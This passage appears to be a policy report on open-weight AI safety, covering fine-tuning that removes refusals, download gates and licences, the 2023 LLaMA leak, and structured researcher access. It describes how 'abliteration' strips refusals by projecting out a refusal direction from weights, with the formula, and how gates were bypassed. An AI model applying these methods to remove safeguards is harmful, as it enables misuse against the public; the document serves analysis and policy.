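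The provider of a hosted service runs the training, so it can impose such measures on every customer. People who download the weights can leave out the safety examples, choose their own objective and train for as long as they like. Developers therefore have to build any defence into the weights before release, and it has to survive whatever training comes later.

Three papers published in 2026 report discouraging results on protecting released weights from harmful fine-tuning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* identified only two published methods with publicly available models that provided some resistance, and noted that harmful fine-tuning could defeat several newer proposals too. *A Few Steps Further* concerns defences that wear away under continued training, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that fine-tuning defences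 are vulnerable to simple attacks. They may still make attacks harder, but a developer should not count on them to keep refusals in place after release.

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering the original training data. Removing the model's refusals would then give an attacker less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI used some of these techniques in its open-weight gpt-oss models. The company reported that even versions it had fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This claim is about what the models can do, so it could hold even if they never refused a request.

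### From harmful answers to actual harm

The experiments leave little doubt that fine-tuning can remove refusals, at least from the models the researchers tested, but they provide much less evidence of how much harm has followed. Most of them measure whether a model complies with a request, and a compliant answer is not always dangerous. In one of Fraser and colleagues' tests, a model asked for political insults replied with a mild remark about the economy, which the automatic judge counted as compliance. Zhan and colleagues used a stricter test, in which an expert judged whether each answer gave useful information. But even a useful answer may add nothing to what a search engine finds, which was the NTIA's point about marginal risk.

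Estimating the actual harm requires knowing how many customers have tried to remove refusals, how many got past the checks, and what they then did with the models. Providers can best collect this information because they can see the training files and how the models are later used. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide explains its safety tests but does not give how many jobs they block. Without such figures, an absence of known incidents could mean that screening works, that few people try, or that nobody traces the harm back to a fine-tuned model.

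The evidence is also limited to a few models, most of them OpenAI's. The best-known experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of both. The results for GPT-4.1 show that a newer model can still become broadly misaligned, but they do not measure how easily it loses its refusals. None of these experiments used GPT-5, which approved customers can fine-tune on Microsoft's service, or Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Microsoft's and Google's services will matter more once OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, and their screening could be better or worse than OpenAI's.

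## Weight downloads behind a licence or an approval form

A developer that lets people download a model's weights can only set conditions before the download, through a licence, a form or a contract, whereas a company that hosts fine-tuning can keep checking a model after a customer has changed it.

### Four kinds of gate

With a click-through licence, the user ticks a box to accept the terms and the download begins. The developer learns almost nothing about the user and turns nobody away. The click still has some legal value, because a court will more readily hold people to terms they agreed to than to terms in a file they may never have opened. Many developers use no gate at all and just put a licence file next to the weights, so anyone can download the weights without reading the licence.

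Some forms have automatic approval, so anyone who fills in the requested details gets access. Google used this kind of gate on Hugging Face for Gemma 3, one of its open-weight model families. Users had to log in and accept Google's terms, and they got access immediately.

If a person reviews the form, the developer can refuse an applicant. A reviewer might check whether the email address belongs to the university the applicant names, or whether the applicant has published any research. A reviewer with thousands of requests will probably check very little.

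A signed contract is usually the strictest gate. The developer deals with a named organisation and can require it to store the weights securely, limit which employees have access and pay damages if it breaks the agreement. A named company also has money and a reputation to lose, unlike an anonymous user who has clicked "agree". Microsoft plans to license its MAI models this way, at first only to companies it works with directly.

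| Gate | What the user does | What the developer learns | Whom the developer can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through licence | Accepts the terms | Little beyond the acceptance | Nobody |
| Form with automatic approval | Accepts the terms and gives details | What users state about themselves | Only people caught by an automatic rule, such as a country block |
| Form with human review | Applies and waits | The same, plus whatever the reviewer checks | Any applicant |
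| Signed contract | Negotiates and signs | Who the organisation is, and often its plans and security | Anyone |

### How Hugging Face handles access requests

Models on Hugging Face are ungated unless their authors turn on access requests. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that to download a gated model, a user has to log in and agree to share a username and email address. By default, approval is automatic. If the author chooses manual approval, the author accepts or rejects each request, and a rejected user cannot ask again. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so every member of a research group is supposed to apply separately.

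The author can add fields to the form, such as the user's company, country and intended use, or a box the user ticks to promise non-commercial use. Users can give false answers. The author can download a report listing each applicant's username, displayed name and email address, the time of the request and whether it was accepted. The author can block an approved user at any time without notice, but this only stops further downloads.

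A program can also grant "manual" approval. When Meta first released Llama 2, it sent applicants to a form on its own website, and Hugging Face suggests that developers who do this use a script to approve the matching accounts. Another developer grants access after the user has paid. An outsider who sees only the form cannot tell whether a person, a script or a payment system decides. Castro's suggestion to the NTIA that weights should count as widely available if approval is automatic would therefore be hard to apply without the developer's help.

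Meta's forms have varied in strictness. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* told users to expect approval for Llama 2 within one working day. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user complained of a long wait for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. Someone suggested using the ungated copies uploaded by Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software. Another user reported in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* that Meta had refused their request on Hugging Face but granted them access to the same model on its own website.

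Some refusals seem to be deliberate. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the user hallowheart from the Harbin Institute of Technology in China asked Meta to reconsider refusing them access to the image models SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. The US government put that university on a list of restricted foreign organisations in 2020, which may be why Meta refused. These are individual complaints, so they show that Meta's gate sometimes keeps people out, but not how often.

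### What the licences allow

Meta's first LLaMA model, in February 2023, came with a licence for non-commercial research only. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, dated 18 July 2023, was much more permissive. It let people use, modify and distribute the model, and let companies build products with it.

The later licence has an exception for very large companies, and Meta kept it for Llama 3. Belshaw notes in *Llama 3 is only free to use until monthly active users* that the free licence stops at 700 million monthly active users. A bigger company has to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The clause counts users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that grows past the limit later is not affected. The clause lets Meta keep the model from a handful of rivals but does nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals fall well below the limit.

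Llama 4 added a regional limit. Meta's use policy withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released are multimodal. Those excluded may still use products that other companies build with the models. The Open Source Initiative forum thread *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* quotes this exclusion next to the licence's grant of "worldwide" rights.

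Hugging Face lets developers block EU users from their gated models, but it identifies those users by IP address, while Meta's licence uses a different test. An engineer at a French company can get past the block by connecting through an American server, although the licence gives the company no rights. An American on a business trip to Paris would be blocked from a model that the licence lets them use.

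Google's terms for Gemma 3 have no threshold for large companies. People may pass on the original model or a modified one if they include the terms and bind recipients to Google's list of prohibited uses. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", uses that it believes break the terms, though in practice it can do this only for copies on its own cloud.

The later Llama licences and the Gemma 3 terms permit redistribution, so someone can lawfully upload an ungated copy if they include the required terms. The form on the original page then stops only people who don't look for a copy elsewhere. A developer that wants the form to control who gets the weights has to forbid redistribution, which probably means the model does not count as "published" under US export law and cannot qualify for the EU's open-source exemption.

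### Which leading models are gated

Some of the most capable open-weight models of late 2026 have custom licences but apparently no approval form. Moonshot AI offers Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence, and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face gives instructions for loading the weights. Amazon's Ergo also has a custom licence, according to Amazon's Hugging Face page. Amazon (2026) announced Ergo on 1 December as a "fully open-weights model", and Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can download it from Hugging Face and run it on their own hardware.

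These models are close to the best closed ones on some tests. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, Amazon reports scores of 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 for Ergo, compared with 71.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 71.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They are far behind on Terminal-Bench Science, where Kimi scored 35.7 and Ergo 21.3, compared with 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot's earlier licence for Kimi K2 was a standard open-source licence that also required any company with more than 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" in its product (Willison, 2026). Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours, and no ordinary computer can run it. Its size therefore limits who can use it more than an approval form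 that accepts everyone would.

Meta has also relaxed its terms for at least one model. Willison (2026) noted in September that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0. This widely used open-source licence has no user threshold, regional limit or list of prohibited uses.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on every task in a comparison reported in *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta invited applications from academics, industrial laboratories, government bodies and civil society groups, and said it would decide case by case. Approved applicants received a link to download the weights. About a week later, someone posted all the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a BitTorrent download.

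In an interview with The Verge, an independent researcher known as shawwn (2023) said he had started the BitTorrent download, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the personal link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and he used it to download the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. He had the model running within about half an hour and told everyone about the link.

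Meta disabled the link within two hours. It then took shawwn 90 minutes to copy the weights to a storage service that charged nothing for downloads. An ordinary service would have charged him thousands of dollars for millions of downloads. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and he assumed that thousands downloaded the model.

Many early users thought LLaMA was bad. According to shawwn, this was because the poor default settings in Meta's sample code made the model repeat itself endlessly. He said he got impressive results after changing a few settings. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that became a standard way to run such models on ordinary computers.

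Meta did not deny the leak in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices. Meta also asked websites to remove the model. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a repository under the username shawwn, and said that most of the copies made by other users also infringed its rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. This made LLaMA harder to find but could not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

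In June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks and what it had done to prevent abuse. They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal and wrote that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (quoted in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 under a much more permissive licence. The leak may not have caused this change, but Meta did not respond to it by tightening access.

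### How the chance of a leak grows

One dishonest or careless recipient was enough to defeat Meta's gate. If N people hold a model's weights and each independently leaks them with probability p, the chance that nobody leaks them is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent for 20 holders and 63 per cent for 1,000. This value of p is invented. Nobody has measured the real one, and estimating it from the LLaMA case would require knowing how many people Meta had approved. The table shows how much the chance depends on p.

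| Holders | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If each of N people with access has a small probability p of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p. A developer can safely admit ten times as many people only if it can make each of them ten times less likely to leak. Careful vetting might achieve that for a few hundred researchers, but hardly for everyone who fills in a form.

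The assumption that leaks are independent is also doubtful. If several holders keep the weights on the same university server, one break-in could expose all their copies. For a given p, such shared risks make the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives, because leaks tend to happen together. But p is probably higher for a famous model, since more people will try to steal it or persuade someone to share it.

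### Copies and altered versions

The formula concerns models that their holders are not allowed to share. People can openly upload altered versions of Llama and Gemma, and many have. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders had tagged as derived from four small base models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. This count excludes untagged versions and those that people have not shared.

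Most people who alter a model aren't trying to make it dangerous, but they may weaken its safety training anyway. Han and Takahashi tested eight relatives of the safety-trained Llama 3.2 1B on public benchmarks. On average, these models scored 4.9 points lower than the original on refusing harmful requests. One of the eight was Meta's base model, which had never had safety training. Excluding that model, the average loss was about 3.1 points. One version lost 14.2 points, while another gained 6.2. The researchers preferred well-documented models, so these results may not be typical.

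Other versions are meant to comply with everything. A popular way to make them is "abliteration", also called refusal ablation, which requires the weights but no training. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, describe how it works. Researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, record its internal activity for both and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a list of numbers, r, that points in the direction associated with refusing. They then replace each weight matrix W that writes to the model's internal state with

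W′ = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that lies along r. If r lay along a single coordinate axis, the formula would set that coordinate of the output to zero. The edited model can no longer express r, the direction that leads it to refuse, but it keeps most of its other abilities. Customers cannot edit weights in this way through hosted fine-tuning.

According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) counted more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly broader set of labels. The growth owes much to Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. The law firm Akerman summarised a Financial Times investigation in which a journalist used Heretic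 to remove the safety training from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without special hardware. Heretic's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total.

These download counts can include repeated and automated downloads, and a model may refuse harmful requests despite its label. In Han and Takahashi's tests, a version labelled as abliterated scored only 1.9 points below the original on safety. The counts also don't separate versions of gated models from versions of ungated ones, so they can't show whether gates reduce the number of altered versions. There is little reason to expect a large reduction, because one approved user can publish an altered copy for everyone else.

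Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure the effect of removing a model's safeguards. They multiplied its accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to weapons and cyberattacks by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. Suppose a small model answers 40 per cent of the questions correctly and a large one 80 per cent, and removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5 to 95 per cent in both. The small model's score rises from 2 to 38 per cent and the large one's from 4 to 76. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the researchers found that this increase, which they call the "safety gap", grew with model size.

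Their score is a rough proxy, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right and choosing an answer from a list is much easier than guiding a person through an attack. But it shows why the official version's refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk of releasing a powerful model.

### Enforcement

Developers have sometimes enforced their rights against people who distribute models, as Meta did with its 2023 notice to GitHub. In May 2026, a representative of Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which then removed all its versions of Llama from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The project also copied its software to a German website and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single host. Neither notice led to a court ruling on whether a model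 licence is binding.

A contract binds only the people who accepted it, so a developer could not enforce its licence in court against someone who found leaked weights on 4chan. The developer would have to rely on copyright, as Meta did in its notice to GitHub. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, because an algorithm, not a human author, sets the numbers.

Misuse is also harder to detect than distribution. Meta could find the Heretic project's models because they were on public websites, but it will rarely know when someone running a model on their own computer breaks the licence.

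Platforms can remove models without a lawsuit. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that had been abliterated, meaning its safeguards had been removed. A user called Audnai had advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker found that Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Hugging Face did not explain why it had taken down one model and not others. Its policy depends on what a model is designed for, which is hard to judge when the same altered model could help a criminal or a security researcher.

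Pressure on platforms may work better for large models. The NTIA noted that people are more likely to run these in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive takedown requests. A person can keep an altered 1-billion-parameter model on a laptop indefinitely, but to run an altered Kimi K3.1 they would probably have to rent servers from a company that can refuse to host it.

### Reasons to use a gate anyway

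A gate can be worthwhile even if determined people get past it, partly for legal reasons. If a user agrees to a licence and then breaks it, the developer can end the licence and perhaps claim damages. The developer can also show that it forbade the use that caused harm, although any limit on liability in the licence does not bind a victim who never agreed to it. Large companies usually follow such terms because they are easy to find and a lawsuit would be expensive for them.

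Records may also deter leaks. The LLaMA leaker left a personal download link in the files, and shawwn thought Meta could easily match it to a name on its list. Whether Meta did so is not publicly known. A more careful leaker would have removed the link, but a developer can make it harder to leak anonymously by changing a few weights slightly in each copy, so that the model itself identifies the recipient. Records also let a developer email everyone it approved if it discovers a serious flaw in a model, which it cannot do for people who downloaded an ungated file.

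Finally, a gate can delay general access. Hugging Face says that authors often use gated models to share early research versions before a wider release. The delay gives selected researchers time to find problems and others time to prepare defences, but only if the weights stay within the group. LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after their gated release. If each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in any month (again an invented figure), the chance of a leak within six months is about 11 per cent for 20 holders and more than 99 per cent for 1,000.

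## Structured access for researchers

A developer that gives copies of a model to selected researchers has to trust each of them not to leak it. It can avoid that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the researchers work with the model there. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name.

### Using a model without holding it

Shevlane defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls should prevent harmful uses, whether or not the user intends harm. The user should also be unable to bypass the controls by altering the model or building another one like it.

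He started from the fact that a model's weights are both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect the file, and with the right computer they can use it to write essays or sort social media posts. A developer can let people use the model in limited ways without giving them the file.

Releasing part of the information doesn't work nearly as well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. People who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot and people who couldn't supply the code couldn't use the model, regardless of whether they had good or bad uses in mind.

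The developer of a hosted model can put controls in the model or in the process for getting access to it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but this would also make the model worse at harmless medical questions. It could instead ask applicants what they plan to do and turn away those who want to diagnose patients. Shevlane also described controls for models that run on a user's own computer, such as training a model to perform well only when the user enters a secret key, but he expected these to be less secure.

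Toby Shevlane's definition of structured access includes ordinary inference APIs, and his main example was OpenAI's API for GPT-3. Hosted fine-tuning also fits if the provider vets the changes customers make. Research access differs from these services when it gives selected people something that ordinary customers don't get.

How deep access goes and who gets it are separate choices. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane called for deeper access for outside researchers and a better system for deciding what people may do with a model, perhaps with a neutral third party making the decisions.

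For deeper access, he suggested that researchers could send their analysis code to the developer, which would run it on the model and send back the results, as some hospitals' data services do with patient records. He left open how much detail the results could contain before someone could use them to rebuild the model.

### What each kind of research needs

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to identify the minimum access needed for different kinds of safety research. They analysed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers. The table summarises their conclusions.

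| Kind of research | Aim | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measure what a model can do and how it behaves | Automated prompting, preferably with fine-tuning and related models to compare |
| Robustness | Make a model resist unusual or hostile inputs | Output probabilities, gradients and fine-tuning |
| Alignment | Make a model act as its users want | Flexible fine-tuning, related models and details of earlier training |
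| Interpretability | Explain how a model works inside | Reading and changing weights and activations, and knowing the architecture |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Gradients show how a small change in each weight would affect a measure of error. The related models Bucknall and Trager had in mind were "model families", whose members differ in one respect, such as size or the amount of fine-tuning. Comparing them can show what causes a behaviour.

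Output probabilities need a little more explanation. Before choosing the next token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with a compliant word one time in a thousand. A researcher who sees only finished answers would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that word once. A researcher who can look up its probability needs one request.

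Access to logits can also expose the model's last layer, which produces them by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix. If the list has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every set of 100,000 logits is a combination of the matrix's 4,096 columns, so someone who collects enough complete sets can work out the layer's width and much of its content. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) cited research that had identified a model's last layer in this way, though nobody had recovered deeper layers. At the time, OpenAI showed only the five highest logits, which makes copying harder but might also leave out a rare word that a researcher is looking for.

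The papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample fit the pattern in the table. Six studied models only through an API, and five of those were evaluations. None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Nearly three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model.

Almost half of the papers Bucknall and Trager reviewed, 32 of 66, used models that the researchers' own organisation had built. The share is probably lower in the field as a whole, because Bucknall and Trager began with publications from five AI companies and research groups and then added papers that cited those publications. Of the 18 papers by academics alone, ten used open models, five used an API and only one used a model built in-house.

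Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said their choice of projects depended largely on which models they could access. One wanted to study how models handle instructions such as "let x stand for this word". GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of early 2023 struggled, and there was little point in studying how a model does something it can't do reliably. This is less of an obstacle now that open-weight models have improved, but few universities can afford to run the largest ones.

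Eight interviewees complained that developers disclosed too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training with human feedback. After publication, he learned that the model had never had that training, which invalidated his explanation. Better documentation would have prevented the mistake without any deeper access to the model.

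Other researchers think evaluators need more access at a minimum. Harrington and Vermeulen report that Anderljung and colleagues also want access to the base model, before the developer adds safeguards, and that Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit requires weights, activations and gradients. The disagreement is partly about what an evaluation should establish. Prompting can prove that a model is able to misbehave, but it can't prove that the model never will. For example, it can miss failures like those of the fine-tuned models that passed standard tests but went wrong when prompts resembled their training data.

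It is less certain that inspecting a model's internals would catch such cases. The interviewees thought interpretability could become very useful for evaluation, but one was fairly confident that no existing method supported firm conclusions about safety. Another compared the field to neuroscience, which has made little progress in 30 years on how the brain works. In 2023, then, deeper access was mainly useful for developing better methods, and auditors could not yet use it to judge a model reliably.

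### What researchers do with open weights

Researchers who download a model's weights can study it without asking its developer for further access. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how researchers use such models. It reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2, and found 258 that needed the weights (242 without duplicates). Many papers used the weights in more than one way.

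| Use of the weights | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Studying its weights, structure or internal activity | 27% |
| Compression | Making it smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Other modification | Changing it in some other way, for instance to improve its efficiency | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge from large amounts of text | 8% |
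| Combination | Merging models, or joining a text model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing how it runs on different machines | 1% |

For comparison, the team found 137 papers that used closed models, nearly all of them only for prompting. None of the papers in the main sample, which covered GPT-4 and Claude 3, fine-tuned those models. The team found eight papers that had fine-tuned an older OpenAI model, but only through a separate search.

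These figures show the range of work that an ordinary API rules out. In one of the papers, researchers used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80 per cent of the time. In another, a team from the University of Virginia and Princeton invented a simpler way to train models on human preferences and tested it on two open models. OpenAI's fine-tuning API would not have let them replace the training method. The figures don't show how much AI research needs open weights, because Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model, for which a closed model would have served just as well.

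Better hosted services could support some of this work. Tinker already lets customers write their own training programs, though only for open-weight models. A developer could give trusted researchers similar commands for a closed model. Hardware benchmarking is harder to do through a hosted service, because testing how a model runs on a new chip requires putting the weights on that chip.

A downloaded model also stays the same. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not say clearly enough which version of a model, or which additional filters, a researcher was using. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, for instance, had a filter that added words to users' prompts to make the people in its pictures more diverse. Someone who studied bias without knowing this would have measured the model and the filter together. When a developer retires a hosted model, nobody outside the company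 can repeat experiments on it.

### Programmes for outside researchers and governments

OpenAI's programmes for researchers mostly offer cheaper use of its ordinary services rather than deeper access to its models. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes free access to ChatGPT for up to 100,000 academics, with training and support for scientific work.

OpenAI also has a programme specifically for research on responsible deployment, risks and social effects. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers at universities, other research organisations and non-profits can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after a year. Applicants must be in a country the API supports. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and checks whether each proposal fits the programme's research priorities. The credits work only on publicly available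 models, so the programme gives researchers no more access than paying customers have.

Money is still a barrier. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments through the API get expensive when the results have to be statistically significant. A thousand dollars helps with that, but it doesn't give an interpretability researcher access to GPT-6's activations.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship offers more support but not much deeper access. OpenAI (2026) announced that the first fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, with priorities that include safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows get a stipend, computing support, mentors from OpenAI and office space in Berkeley, and OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or data set. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that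 fellows receive API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Governments have asked for access to models before they go on sale. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that outside experts would help test their models before release. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes to test leading models or arrange for others to do so. Harrington and Vermeulen pointed out in 2024 that the British and American arrangements for outside researchers were voluntary. The testing arrangement in the US order of June 2026 is also voluntary. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, OpenAI called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments.

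Services that let outsiders study a closed model's internals remotely have been proposed for longer than they have operated. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, proposed giving auditors a mock version of a system and its data. The auditors would write and debug their code on the mock version, and the developer would then run it on the real system. Twitter worked with OpenMined on letting outside groups audit its models and data sets. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much such methods would reveal. One thought researchers could map some structures inside a model without seeing the actual numbers, while another thought the results would inevitably reveal a lot about the architecture.

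### Trusted users in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI gives approved users a model that refuses fewer requests. The same request can come from someone protecting a network or someone attacking it, so a filter that blocks attackers also hinders defenders. Many defenders had complained of frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

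Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how responses differed by level of access in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a publicly known software flaw, while the version for approved users wrote one. The approved version refused to try the attack on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model for a smaller group, tried it.

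The programme is now part of a product called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for those who do advanced work such as developing attacks to test a system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, such as getting round a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

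Blue access made so little difference on this test because it turned off filters outside the model, and Sol still refused because of its safety training. OpenAI had to train a different model to remove those refusals. Blue was meant for less risky tasks, such as analysing malware, so the test doesn't show that it is useless to defenders.

By late November 2026, OpenAI was keeping standard safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for users in the Blue tier and reducing refusals only for those in the Red tier. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and API requests to it must come from an approved network address. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission to any tier.

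Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. OpenAI checks their identity and monitors their use. Since 1 September, it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys.

Through this kind of trusted access, Daybreak users can get answers that other customers can't, but they see no more of the model's internals. The programme is for people who defend computer systems, so a researcher who wants to find out how dangerous GPT-6 Cyber is, but has no network to protect, may not qualify.

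### Who chooses the critics

OpenAI chooses the participants in all of its programmes. Harrington and Vermeulen found the same arrangement when they reviewed six developers in 2024, and warned that it lets a company favour research that suits its own priorities or threatens its business less. They also thought the selection processes might lack the staff and transparency needed to earn trust. This is evidence that developers have the opportunity and a motive to turn away critics, but it doesn't show how often they have done so. Outsiders can hardly find out unless companies publish whom they reject and why.

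Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He replied that open release lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say in what others do with it. Surveillance software, for example, helps an employer far more than an employee, even if both can download it freely. He argued that the public needs a part in setting the rules for access if it is to have real power over AI. This is a good answer to someone who wants control over how others use AI, but a weaker one to a critic who only wants to test a model, because testing requires only the freedom to use a copy.

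One remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide which researchers get access. Bucknall and Trager suggested a board independent of the company's own research, or a separate organisation that acts as an intermediary between developers and researchers. Shevlane imagined a platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could do what. It would also help university laboratories that can't afford to run a secure service. Harrington and Vermeulen want policymakers to create an independently run access programme.

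An intermediary could still become a bottleneck or come to depend on AI developers for money. Bucknall and Trager warned that a carelessly designed one could break competition law or strengthen the leading developers. It also needs developers to provide the technical access, and a developer that dislikes its decisions can leave a voluntary scheme.

Legal protection for good-faith testing would help researchers who already have an account. Testing safeguards often means asking for things that the terms of service forbid, and a developer may suspend the account or even sue. OpenAI tells participants in its research programme that its usage policies still apply to them and that they can appeal a suspension they think is a mistake. Even government-commissioned research can trigger enforcement, as when the Canadian institute's account was flagged after a test about political campaigning.

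Under a safe harbour, the developer would promise not to punish people who test responsibly and report what they find. Harrington and Vermeulen thought the promises in force in 2024 might be too weak to remove the fear of legal action. A company's promise also can't stop other people from suing, such as a copyright holder whose text appears in a model's output. Only legislation could protect researchers from such lawsuits. A safe harbour would not give interpretability researchers access to activations, or help someone whose application the developer has rejected.

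A law requiring access would directly address the problem of researchers being turned down. The EU already has a precedent in Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. But the article covers platform data and doesn't give researchers a right to examine a model. Harrington and Vermeulen found that, as of August 2024, the EU's AI Act required testing of the riskiest general-purpose models but set no minimum conditions for outside researchers' access.

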